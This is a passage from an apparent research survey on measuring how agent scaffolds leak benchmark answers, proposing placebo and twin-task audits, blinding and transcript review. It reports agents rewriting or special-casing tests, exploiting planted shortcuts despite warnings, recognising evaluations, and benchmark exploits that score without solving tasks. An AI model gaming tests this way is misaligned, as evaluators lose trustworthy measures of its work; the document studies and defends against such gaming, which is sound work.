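Applied to pairs of scores given above, this yields:

| Comparison | Scores | Difference | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% and 55.4% | 9.5 points | 0.9% |
| Inkling on the cleaned SWE-Bench Pro | 84.1% and 91.6% | 7.5 points | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA, harder level | 56% and 84% | 28 points | 9.3% |

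So a change of scaffold can move a model several places up a leaderboard and still explain less than 1% of the variance. By the same measure, the model explains less than 3% in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, and few people would conclude that the choice of model doesn't matter.

Whether the scaffold or the model affects scores more also depends on which scaffolds and models are compared. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three models with each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Changing the scaffold moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. The average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance between models. The same calculation on the table from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives a ratio of about 0.2.

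Both ratios depend on the models and scaffolds compared, so neither holds for agents in general. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked models with nearly equal leaderboard scores and built scaffolds that ranged from a bare loop to one with self-checks and error recovery. This design makes a high ratio likely, and they do not claim that 7.8 holds elsewhere. The three models in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* were less evenly matched, and two of them solved so many tasks that no scaffold could have added much. Leaving out Inkling raises the ratio from 0.2 to 0.8.

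The fourth view therefore holds for some strong models on tasks they nearly always solve. It fails for Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4, where the same model ranged from 30% to 57%, and it fails badly for small models. In *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), a model with about 2 billion parameters scored 0.821 in the paper's own scaffold and 0.271 in the best of three others. The model often stopped before producing the required file, and Mingbird checks for that file before it lets a run end.

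None of these comparisons separates general help from leakage. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from the original SWE-bench Pro, where agents could find fixes in the Git history, and one scaffold may have made this easier than the other. The specialised CORE-Bench scaffold has prompts written for that benchmark's kind of task, which may contain sound advice, knowledge of the test items or both. Kapoor and colleagues had already excluded one scaffold because its examples came from the TAU-bench test. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* the agents had no access to the network or to later commits, so retrieved fixes cannot explain Inkling's gap. Other differences between the scaffolds could.

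### A skill file on calendar arithmetic

The four views are easiest to compare on a borderline case. Suppose a scaffold contains a skill file on calendar arithmetic. The file's instructions are to add the month, carry the year if the month passes 12, and only then trim the day. The file does not mention the library or its loan program, but passing the hidden December test requires exactly this method. On a benchmark of 100 date bugs, the agent solves 40 without the file and 70 with it.

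Wang and Huang distinguish facts about a task from knowledge of how to carry out work, such as when to check that a file exists. The skill file falls between the two because it teaches a method from the field that the benchmark covers. The views therefore differ on this file, although a file that listed the test dates would be unacceptable under all of them.

An evaluator who follows Chollet would report 40, because a person worked out the method and wrote it down. If the agent had written the file itself after failing on other date bugs, the evaluator could credit the agent with learning, as long as the comparison accounted for that extra practice.

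Evaluators who score the model and scaffold together would report 70 and publish the file with the score. Maintainers of a library who plan to use the same scaffold want to know how many of their own bugs the agent will fix, and they don't care whether the knowledge is in the model or in a text file. If the evaluators also reported 40, a buyer with a different scaffold would know what to expect without the file.

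A safety tester would consider date bugs harmless, but the file could instead teach a way to break into a certain type of server. The tester would include such a file, since an attacker could write or download the same instructions. The tester might even improve it, which the first evaluator would think made the measurement worse.

The fourth view predicts that the file will make little difference, which a trial can check. Here the file changes the score by 30 points, so the prediction is wrong. It would be right for a model that already solves 99 of the 100 bugs without the file.

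More facts would settle some of this disagreement. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 new date bugs after the file is finished. If the agent again solves 40 without the file and 70 with it, the file gives general help, and the December test needed it only by coincidence. If the agent solves 40 and 45, 25 of the original 30 points were specific to the old test items, even if the person who wrote the file had never seen them. The score of 70 would then overstate how well the agent would do on the library's own bugs and on the new servers that concern the safety tester. The score of 40 would still hold, which is a practical advantage of testing without the file, although it leaves out the five points of help that any user could have had.

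More data would not settle the rest. Even if the scores on the new bugs are 40 and 70, a researcher studying the model needs the 40, and a library buying the system needs the 70.

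## Experiments that measure what a scaffold supplies

New date bugs can show whether a skill file helps beyond the old test, but deleting the file for comparison also shortens the prompt and may remove instructions the agent needs to work at all. Pfungst avoided this kind of problem by comparing Clever Hans's answers when the questioner did and did not know the solution. The audit below would make the same comparison with agents. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but nobody appears to have run them all on one agent.

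### Four runs on two sets of tasks

The evaluator prepares two scaffolds. The full scaffold is the one suspected of leakage. The placebo scaffold has the same form and length, but irrelevant text replaces anything that might be specific to the test. In the library example, the evaluator would replace the sentence about December loans in the context file with an equally long sentence about the colours of the shelf labels.

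The evaluator also needs two sets of tasks, the benchmark's originals and a twin for each one of the same kind and difficulty. Someone who has not read the scaffold writes the twins after the builders have frozen it. A twin of the library task might involve a parking program that miscounts permits running through 29 February, with a bug report that again mentions only some of the failing cases.

The agent attempts both sets with both scaffolds. Let $S$ be the share of tasks solved, with $F$ and $P$ for the full and placebo scaffolds and $O$ and $T$ for the originals and twins. The estimate of leakage is

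$$L = (S_{F,O} - S_{P,O}) - (S_{F,T} - S_{P,T})$$

The left-hand bracket is everything the suspect text adds to performance on the benchmark. The right-hand bracket is what the same text adds on new tasks of the same kind, which is general help. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the part that is specific to the benchmark.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each set has 200 tasks:

| | Full scaffold | Placebo scaffold | Gain |
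|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 140 (70%) | 104 (52%) | 18 points |
| Twins | 108 (54%) | 102 (51%) | 3 points |

About 15 of the 18 points are specific to the test. The whole system should solve about 54% of new bugs, not 70%.

To work out a margin of error, the evaluator counts the tasks whose result changed with the scaffold. Suppose that the agent solved 44 originals only with the full scaffold and 8 only with the placebo, and that the counts for the twins are 20 and 14. If $b$ and $c$ are the two counts in a set of $n$ tasks, the standard error of the gain is

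$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

This gives standard errors of 3.4 points for the originals and 2.9 for the twins. If the two sets are independent, the standard error of the leakage estimate is $\sqrt{3.4^2+2.9^2} \approx 4.5$ points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 6 to 24 points. Some leakage is very likely, but its size is uncertain. With only 50 tasks in each set, the same proportions would give an interval from about −2 to 32 points, which would not rule out zero leakage.

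*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) tested a coding skill based on the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 3 of the 163 tasks only with the skill and 2 only without it, a net gain of 0.6 percentage points (interval −1.8 to 3.1). A placebo of the same length did slightly better than the skill.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, used nearly the same subtraction as the four-run design. They kept the tasks but changed how the benchmark presented them, for instance by reordering the fields in tool output. On 21 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, a scaffold tuned by an AI model beat its starting version by 8.57 points in the usual format but only 3.81 in the changed one. An AI agent had searched for changes that would lower a tuned scaffold's score, so the changed format was less favourable than a typical one. With so few tasks, the intervals around the individual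 scores are about 30 points wide.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared a scaffold's gains on the tasks used to tune it with its gains on new tasks, but did not include a placebo. The researchers had an AI optimiser tune the scaffold on three tasks and then froze it. The average score rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on others from the same family, but showed no clear gain on unrelated tasks. About half of the gain therefore carried over to similar tasks, although an estimate based on three tasks is uncertain.

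### What a placebo has to imitate

SkillsBench compared agents with a skill to agents without one. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, added a placebo. They tested 31 public web-development skills on 50 projects of 20 tasks each. For every relevant skill, they also tried an irrelevant one whose length differed by no more than 5%. The table splits the change in the success rate, in percentage points, when agents had two attempts at each task:

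| Model | Total change with the relevant skill | Effect of an irrelevant skill of equal length | Remaining effect of the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

For Sonnet and Qwen, most or all of the harm came from adding text of that length, regardless of its content. The skill's content appears to have helped Qwen a little when compared with the placebo, though it would appear harmful if compared only with using no skill.

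A placebo can also show that a skill library adds nothing. *SkillCenter* (2026) used three irrelevant skills of matching length as the placebo, and skills found by keyword search never did better. Even the ideal skill for a task made a decisive difference only when the model lacked the knowledge it contained.

The control prompt should not tell the model that it is in an experiment. In *Agent Skills Matter* (2026), the prompt for the no-skill condition begins by saying that this is an experimental condition and that using any skill file will fail it. The researchers needed some such instruction because the skill remained installed, but the notice may itself change how the model behaves. A placebo scaffold avoids this risk because it contains no such notice.

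An evaluator could write the placebo by adapting a procedure from *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026). The researchers rewrote the 88 skill documents of SkillsBench in four styles. They listed each document's essential content, then checked that the new versions kept it and added nothing unsupported. For a placebo, the evaluator would instead check that none of the listed content remains. The researchers acknowledge that differences in length, order and formatting may survive such checks.

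A placebo must also leave the tools working. Suppose the suspect context file explains how to call `edit_file`, and replacing this explanation makes half of the otherwise successful placebo runs fail. In the worked example, the placebo scores would drop to 26% and 25.5%, and the gains would rise to 44 and 28.5 points. The leakage estimate would barely change, at 15.5 points, because the damage affects both sets alike, but general help would appear almost ten times its true size. A fault that affected only the originals would change the leakage estimate by its full effect.

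If the placebo broke every run, the estimate would be the 16-point difference between the two full-scaffold scores. The placebo would not control for difficulty or memorization of training data.

Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they stripped down the scaffold of their trade-data benchmark. The weakest models sometimes mishandled faulty requests and sometimes failed at the mechanical job of copying out the cleaned records, and the score did not distinguish between these failures. The researchers then tried a half-scaffold that did the mechanical work but left the model to decide whether to retry or skip a faulty request. An evaluator can check a placebo by counting garbled calls and crashes under both scaffolds and including a few easy tasks that any agent with working tools should solve.

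### Twins that are too hard or too similar

If the twins differ in difficulty from the originals, the subtraction can show leakage where none exists. Suppose a scaffold contains no test knowledge and triples the odds of solving any task. An agent that solves 50% of the originals with the placebo will solve 75% with the full scaffold. If the twins are harder and the agent solves only 10% of them with the placebo, it will solve 25% with the full scaffold. The gains are 25 and 15 points, so the apparent leakage is 10 points. Twins that are much too easy cause the same error, because the agent has little left to gain on them.

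As a first check, the placebo scores in the worked example are 52% and 51%, so the two sets seem equally hard on average. But two sets with similar averages can still contain different mixes of tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) finds that tuning a scaffold mainly helps on tasks that the model already solves some of the time. So there is more room for improvement on a set where the agent solves every task half of the time than on one where it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Running the placebo several times on each task would show how often the agent solves it.

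In *Bad Genius*, Zhu and colleagues built Syn-Ledger, an artificial benchmark of bookkeeping questions with shortcuts that they could remove completely. Removing them also made the test much harder, and the starting scaffold's score fell from 81.9% to 15.2%. The tuned scaffold's lead over the starting one shrank from 11.7 points to 3.0. The added difficulty could explain some of that drop but probably not all of it, because tuning multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 3.2 with the shortcuts and by only 1.2 without them.

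Twins can also resemble the originals too closely, which makes the leakage estimate too low. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, studied scaffolds that AI agents had tuned on benchmark tasks. An AI auditor searched each tuned scaffold for shortcuts and disabled them, leaving the rest alone, and a person reviewed the changes. The researchers also gave the starting scaffold as much computing effort as the tuned one used, for example by letting it vote over several attempts. They then divided the gain into three parts:

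$$\begin{aligned}
\text{overfitting} &= S_{\text{tuned}} - S_{\text{shortcuts disabled}}\\
\text{extra effort} &= S_{\text{start, extra effort}} - S_{\text{start}}\\
\text{remainder} &= S_{\text{shortcuts disabled}} - S_{\text{start, extra effort}}
\end{aligned}$$

In the 21 settings where tuning had clearly raised the score, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra effort for 14%. The auditor may have missed some shortcuts, so Ding and colleagues treat the 54% as a lower bound.

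One of the benchmarks, the multiple-choice mathematics test LiveMath, shows how testing on new tasks can fail to reveal a leak. In 21 of the 35 tuning questions, one option was a statement that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved. This option was the right answer all 21 times. All three tuning methods put this pattern into the scaffold.

The held-out questions had the same pattern. With a tuned scaffold, a small Qwen model correctly answered all 53 that contained that option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score on these new questions was 60%, which a reader could easily mistake for mathematical ability.

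Twins written from the benchmark's templates would share such patterns, so the four-run design would count the benefit as general help. An evaluator can reduce this risk by having outsiders write the twins from a plain description of the skill under test. Another check is to change the presentation, as Zhu and colleagues did. One of their tuned scaffolds for questions about US Treasury documents included the sensible rule to keep a unit for every number. On the questions used for tuning, the scaffold raised the score by 8.16 points, but it lowered the score by 5.10 points when the search tool returned the same text in a different format.

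### When the prompt names the test

A scaffold can also help a model recall answers from its training. Ordinary training contamination largely cancels out in the four-run design, because a model that has memorised a solution can use it with either scaffold. But if only the full scaffold names the benchmark, and the name helps the model recognise the task, the score will rise on the originals and not on the twins. The audit would classify the whole gain as leakage, even though the solution came from the model's memory.

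Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested what happens when a prompt names a famous psychology experiment. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge which of three lines matches another line after hearing the rest of the group give the same wrong answer. Bose put the group's answers into the prompt and either stated or left out that this was a replication of Asch's experiment. The task was the textbook one or an invented one about matching strings of symbols. The table gives the percentage of trials in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B followed the group, with 120 trials in each cell:

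| | Textbook task | Invented task |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment not named | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Experiment named | 83.3 | 39.2 |

In some replies to the named version, the model stated the right answer and then overrode it. The four-run subtraction gives $83.3 - 39.2 = 44.1$ points specific to the textbook task. This figure is rough because Bose used one scenario per version and did not match the versions' difficulty across models.

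The effect of naming the experiment in the prompt depended on the model and the experiment. Without a personality description in the prompt, two Llama models followed the group in less than 1% of trials, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. Another experiment tested whether a model prefers a safe option more when the outcomes appear as gains than when they appear as losses. Naming that experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's framing effect from 0.02 to 0.62 on the textbook scenario and from 0.02 to 0.79 on an invented one. Memory of the textbook's wording cannot explain the larger effect on the invented scenario, although the model may have known what such experiments usually find.

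An evaluator can check for recall in an agent test by adding only the benchmark's name to the placebo scaffold. If this raises the score on the originals, the name has probably triggered recall. The evaluator can also repeat the audit with a model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. Such a model has no solutions to remember, but it can still use a leaked one.

### Chance differences between runs

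In the worked example, many of the 34 twins whose result changed with the scaffold may be tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails even with the same scaffold. This variation does not bias the leakage estimate, but it can make a harmless scaffold look leaky or hide a real leak.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that the same starting scaffold, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, scored 59.4% in one comparison and 56.9% in another, even though each figure was an average over two runs. They also tuned scaffolds on 45 tasks, selected the best versions on 10 others and tested them on a further 34. The average score over three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning. The individual models' scores changed by +1.2, 0 and −1.4 points, all less than the 2.5-point difference between the two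 results for the unchanged scaffold.

An evaluator can measure this variation by running the placebo scaffold twice on the same tasks and counting the results that change. Several runs of each task make the estimate more precise, but only up to a point. With $r$ runs of each of $n$ tasks under each scaffold, the variance of the gain on one set is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{gain}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{run}}^2/r}{n}$$

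where $\sigma_{\text{task}}^2$ is the variation in the true gain between tasks and $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ is the chance variation in the measured gain on a single task. More runs reduce only the chance variation. Once that is small, the evaluator needs more tasks.

### The scaffold without the task

The four runs estimate how much test knowledge adds to a score, but not where that knowledge comes from. A scaffold-only run can help find the source by withholding information needed to solve the task, as partial-input baselines do in language inference. In Terminal-Bench's password task, for example, the evaluator could replace the disk image with an empty one. If the agent still returned the 23-character password, the password would have come from the scaffold, from training or from somewhere else in the environment. A second run with the same empty disk and the placebo scaffold would then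 show whether the suspect text was responsible.

The evaluator must withhold enough that the agent cannot work out the fix. Without the bug report, a capable agent might still find the bug in the library's program by reading `loans.py`, so the evaluator would have to withhold the program too. If the agent still rewrote the correct line with the right variable names, that would be strong evidence of a stored solution. If it failed to, smaller hints could still be present. The sentence about December loans, for example, is useless to an agent without the program but valuable to one that has it.

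The evaluator can also remove the model instead of the task. Ding and colleagues found a scaffold that completed every tuning task in ALFWorld, a benchmark of household chores in simulated rooms, without calling the model. The scaffold had grown from 66 lines of code to 503 while being tuned for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. It contained a table of likely places for 47 objects and fixed procedures, such as taking anything that needed cooling to the fridge.

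The tuned ALFWorld scaffolds also did almost perfectly on held-out tasks, including some types missing from the tuning set. Testing with twins might therefore have missed the problem, which a run with the model disconnected would have exposed at once.

### Tests that no honest repair can pass

Another control uses tasks that an agent cannot pass by following the instructions. For example, the evaluator could change the library's December test to expect 1 February instead of 31 January. Every correct repair would then fail, so a pass would mean that the agent had acted improperly or that the test set-up was faulty.

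Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made two altered versions of each of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. One version had a single wrong expected value in its tests, and the other had an added test that contradicted an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, they checked that neither the official repair nor an empty one could pass, and removed the 8.8% of single-value changes and 3.4% of contradictions that failed this check.

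The agents could read and edit the tests, but the prompt told them not to change them and to stop if they found a flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong value and 54% of those whose tests had a contradiction. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests had one wrong value. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others added special cases for the tests to their code, or created objects that Python would treat as equal to whatever the test expected.

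These rates depended on the scaffold. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, changing the prompt lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%, without significantly changing its score on ordinary tasks. Letting agents submit several times, with feedback on the failed tests, raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. But it also raised the rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%, so some of the benefit may come from fitting the tests rather than repairing the program.

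An audit for scaffold leakage should keep the tests hidden. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding them reduced passes to nearly zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from code that allowed for several possible expectations. A substantial pass rate with hidden tests would suggest that the tests were reaching the agent by another route, such as an uploaded test folder or revealing feedback. A low pass rate would not rule out stored answers in the scaffold, because an answer recorded before the evaluator changed the tests would lead the agent to the old, correct repair, which now fails.

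### Shortcuts that an agent can ignore

Impossible tasks leave the agent no honest way to pass. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when they can choose between an honest solution and a shortcut. The researchers created data tables and asked agents to predict one column from 50 others and get the best score they could on a public test. They planted shortcuts in the public test and left them out of a hidden one.

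In one type of table, groups of rows came from the same source, such as a device, and the same devices appeared in the training data and the public test. The value to predict was

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

An agent can learn the relationship $\beta^{\top}x$ from the columns. The offset $b_e$ of device $e$ does not depend on the columns, but an agent can look it up in the training rows for that device. This lookup is useless in the hidden test because every device there is new. The gap between the public and hidden scores therefore measures reliance on the lookup, much as comparing originals with twins measures reliance on leaked knowledge.

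Seven agents made 180 attempts each. On average, two AI judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the tables with shared devices and 72.5% for tables in which the training data contained near-copies of test rows. It was 16.3% for tables of pure noise, where no legitimate method could do better than chance. The median gap in prediction error between the public and hidden tests was 1.005 for the solutions classified as reward hacking and 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this gap does not independently confirm their verdicts.

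The term "reward hacking" is debatable for the device tables. Using a device's past readings makes sense if future data will come from the same devices, and in half of the runs nothing in the prompt ruled it out. In the other half, the prompt included a warning against this kind of overlap and other leaks, but the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without it. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%. Moving GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from their developers' scaffolds to OpenCode made no significant difference, so the tendency does not seem to depend much on those scaffolds.

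### A planted wrong answer

The most direct way to find out whether an agent takes answers from its scaffold is to plant a wrong one there. Like the test that shows the client and facilitator different pictures, this separates two sources that normally agree. The evaluator could add a note to the library's context file that a loan made on 31 December falls due on 27 January. A planted date of 30 January would be a poor choice, because an agent that mistook a month for 30 days would reach it without the note.

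Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the evaluator plants wrong answers in 40 tasks. The agent returns the planted answer in 22 of them, but gives that same wrong answer in only 1 when it isn't planted. So the planting accounts for about 21 of the answers, or just over half of the tasks. This test shows what the agent does when its scaffold contains an answer. It doesn't show that half of the agent's benchmark score came from leaks. The four runs estimate how much the scaffold's actual contents raised the score.

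The 18 tasks in which the agent did not return the planted answer are harder to interpret. The agent may have overlooked the note, relied on its own work instead, or detected the error. If it often detects errors, the test understates how much it would rely on a correct hint, which contains no error to detect. The four-run estimate is unaffected as long as the evaluator keeps the planted errors out of those runs.

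*ImpossibleBench* shows that some models can spot such contradictions when they have a way to report them. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by asking for human help. This option lowered GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Noticing a problem does not always stop an agent from exploiting it. Prasad and colleagues had an AI judge look for signs of awareness in runs classified as reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, the judge found such signs in at least 88% of those runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed such signs in all of its reward-hacking runs, and in about a third it explicitly questioned whether the shortcut was valid, but still submitted the solution.

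An evaluator can test whether the agent notices planted errors by planting correct answers in another 40 tasks of similar difficulty. If the agent uses the correct answers much more often than the wrong ones, it is probably checking planted answers against the task. Planted errors should be hard to refute without solving the task, and each should go into a fresh run so that finding one does not make the agent suspicious of the rest.

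## Blinding scaffold builders and checking transcripts

The four-run audit measures a leak that is already in the scaffold. Evaluators can prevent many leaks by hiding the test items from whoever builds the scaffold, much as medical trials hide treatment assignments from patients and assessors. They have to read transcripts to find the leaks that still get through.

### Who could work without knowing what

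Six jobs in an agent evaluation involve choices that can bias the result. A small team may give all six to one person, so blinding usually starts with adding a second or third person.

| Who | What to withhold | Bias this prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task author | The scaffold's contents | Writing tasks that happen to suit or defeat the scaffold | Some tasks may need a tool the scaffold lacks |
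| Scaffold builder | The test items and any results on them | Putting test knowledge into prompts, tools or files | The builder needs separate practice tasks, and the scaffold may fit the test less well |
| Operator | Which scaffold is the full one and which the placebo | Rescuing or repeating failed runs of the favoured version | Faults take longer to diagnose |
| Grader | Which model and scaffold produced the work | Leniency in doubtful cases | Someone must strip identifying signs from the work |
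| Transcript reviewer | Whether the attempt passed | Looking harder for misconduct in surprising successes | The reviewer has less context and may make more errors |
| Analyst | Which label belongs to which scaffold | Choosing exclusions that favour the expected result | Odd data are harder to recognise |

The builder's row matters most for scaffold leakage because the builder can tell the model about December loans. A biased analyst can't do that, but can still make a comparison look better than it is. The grader's row matters when a person or a model judges a report or a design, and hardly matters when hidden tests in code decide the result.

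An AI builder is in one respect easier to blind than a person, because the evaluator can seal it off, log everything it reads and start a fresh copy for the next benchmark, whereas a person who has read the test can't forget it. But the AI may have seen a public benchmark during training, and it could then write a tip about one of the tasks from memory. The evaluator can prevent this by using tasks written after the builder's training ended, but not by sealing it off.

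The model under test is harder to blind than any of the people involved. NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation, and that a model may recognize an evaluation without mentioning it.

### A sequence for a blinded test

1. The builder tunes the scaffold on practice tasks, freezes it and deposits a fingerprint of its files with an outsider.
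2. The task author, who has not seen the scaffold, deposits a fingerprint of the hidden tasks.
3. A checker with access to both searches the scaffold for overlap with the tasks.
4. A key-holder labels the full and placebo scaffolds A and B at random, then releases the hidden tasks to the operator.
5. The operator runs A and B in mixed order, following a written rule about which crashed runs to repeat.
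6. The grader scores the work, and reviewers read the transcripts without seeing the scores.
7. The analyst settles the exclusions and the calculation, knowing only the labels.
8. The key-holder reveals which label was which, and the team publishes the result.

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from the files. Changing a single comma produces a different string, so anyone who later receives the scaffold can check that it is the one the builder froze. A version name is a poor substitute for a hash. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The reports had used different scaffolds, one of them the official scaffold. Its version label had since changed, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi could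 not tell which version the report had used.

A matching fingerprint proves only that the files are the same, and they may have contained a leak from the start. It also doesn't cover anything the scaffold fetches from a server during a run, so the operator has to copy that material into the frozen scaffold or block it.

Revealing which scaffold is which only late in the analysis matters because analysts' choices can change the result. In Starace's GAIA experiment, a scaffold's advantage was either 28 points or 14, depending on how the analyst treated attempts spoiled by a connection fault, and either choice was defensible. An analyst who must choose before learning which scaffold is which can't pick the figure they prefer. NAAIMES describes a fuller precaution, preregistration, in which a team writes and approves its experiments and draft reports before it starts work with the model.

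### Searching the scaffold for the test

The simplest check before a run compares text. The checker splits the scaffold $s$ and each test item $t$ into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. If $G$ is the set of sequences in a text, the overlap is

$$o = \frac{|G(s)\cap G(t)|}{|G(t)|}$$

A bug report of 60 words contains 56 sequences of five consecutive words. If all are different and 14 also occur in the scaffold, the overlap is 25%, and the checker should read the passage. Scaffolds and tests share ordinary commands and stock phrases, so no single threshold suits every benchmark. The scaffold's overlap with the twin tasks provides a baseline, because the builder can't have seen those tasks.

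Short strings can leak more than long ones, because a file name, a constant or an expected output may be the whole answer. A search for five-word sequences will miss these. In the library example, the hidden test contains `date(2024, 12, 31)` while the context file might say "31 December 2024", so the checker must first convert dates to one format. Even then, the search won't find a paraphrased hint such as "remember the turn of the year".

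A search of the scaffold's code will also miss disguised text. According to Terminal-Bench, the solutions stored in OB-1's program were encrypted. But the scaffold has to decrypt a solution before the model can read it as ordinary text, so the checker should run the same search on the prompts and tool results in the transcripts.

The checker also has to avoid telling the builder what the search finds. A builder who reads "line 14 resembles hidden item 32" learns what item 32 is about. It is safer to record the passage as suspect text to be replaced in the placebo scaffold.

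### Auditing the benchmark

A clean scaffold does not help much if the benchmark exposes the answers. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in 2025, was an early systematic attempt to find such faults. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) describes the checklist as having 10 criteria for whether only an agent with the target ability can succeed, 20 for whether a passing grade means success, and 13 for reporting. The checklist's developers applied it to ten benchmarks. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, they found file-system faults that could expose answers to the agent. They also found that TAU-bench counted empty replies as successes.

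*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to find ways of scoring highly on benchmarks without doing the tasks. In ten popular benchmarks, it found 219 flaws in eight classes, one of which is answers shipped with the test. It also produced a working exploit for each benchmark. The exploits solved no tasks but got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. These results show that an agent could exploit such flaws, but not how often agents do so in ordinary runs.

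BenchJack can also propose repairs to a benchmark and then attack the repaired version. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, this lowered the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. A different attacker might still find exploits. The team also turned its findings into 30 yes-or-no questions for designers to answer before a release.

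However, BenchJack does not cover scaffold leakage. Its demonstrations must use a default or minimal agent and only information that a model could observe during the test. Storing solutions in the scaffold breaks those rules, so a benchmark could pass this audit even if many of its leaderboard entries came from leaky scaffolds.

Auto Benchmark Audit, described in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged at least one major fault in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. The fault categories are unclear instructions, unsuitable environments, and unfair or incorrect grading. There is no category for leaked answers.

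The best check on the 25.7% figure is to compare the audit's findings with repairs that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had made independently. The audit found 14 of the 21 faults they had repaired, or 17 counting partial matches. About 58% of its findings on those tasks closely matched a repair, though some of the others may be faults that the maintainers missed. That test used Opus 4.6 with transcripts, while the large survey that produced the 25.7% used only task files, so the survey probably contains both false alarms and omissions.

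Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Faulty tasks lower scores and leaks raise them, so an evaluator who corrects only one of the two can end up with a less accurate score.

### How well people and models read transcripts

AISI has people review the transcripts behind all its published capability evaluations. It knows of no successful cheat in the results it reports, though its reviewers could have missed one. Reviewers also cannot always read everything, since some evaluations cited by Mohl and colleagues use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task.

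Most large reviews therefore begin with a model. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several models read each transcript with a list of known kinds of cheating. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases that averaged at least 5. CAISI started with deliberately "overzealous" reviewers, because a person can discard a false alarm but never sees a case that the models missed. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide from several evaluators including AISI and CAISI, adds that models sometimes report things that plainly aren't in the transcript. Requiring them to cite the passage reduces such errors.

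Mohl and colleagues measured how accurate model reviewers are. They wrote instructions for finding four kinds of fault, froze them, and compared the verdicts of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with human grades. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of clean transcripts that it does not flag.

| Fault | GPT-5.4: sensitivity | GPT-5.4: specificity | Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity | Sonnet 4.6: specificity |
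|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had access to the answer | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Required answer format unclear | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Task open to guessing | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Broken tool | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.92 |

These figures look better than they would feel in practice, because most transcripts are clean. If a share $\pi$ of transcripts contains a real case, and the reviewer has sensitivity $a$ and specificity $b$, the share of its flags that are correct is

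$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)(1-b)}$$

If the agent had access to the answer in 20 of 1,000 transcripts, GPT-5.4 would flag 14 of those and about 157 clean ones, so only 8% of its flags would be correct. A person would have to read about 171 transcripts instead of 1,000, but would still miss six of the 20 cases.

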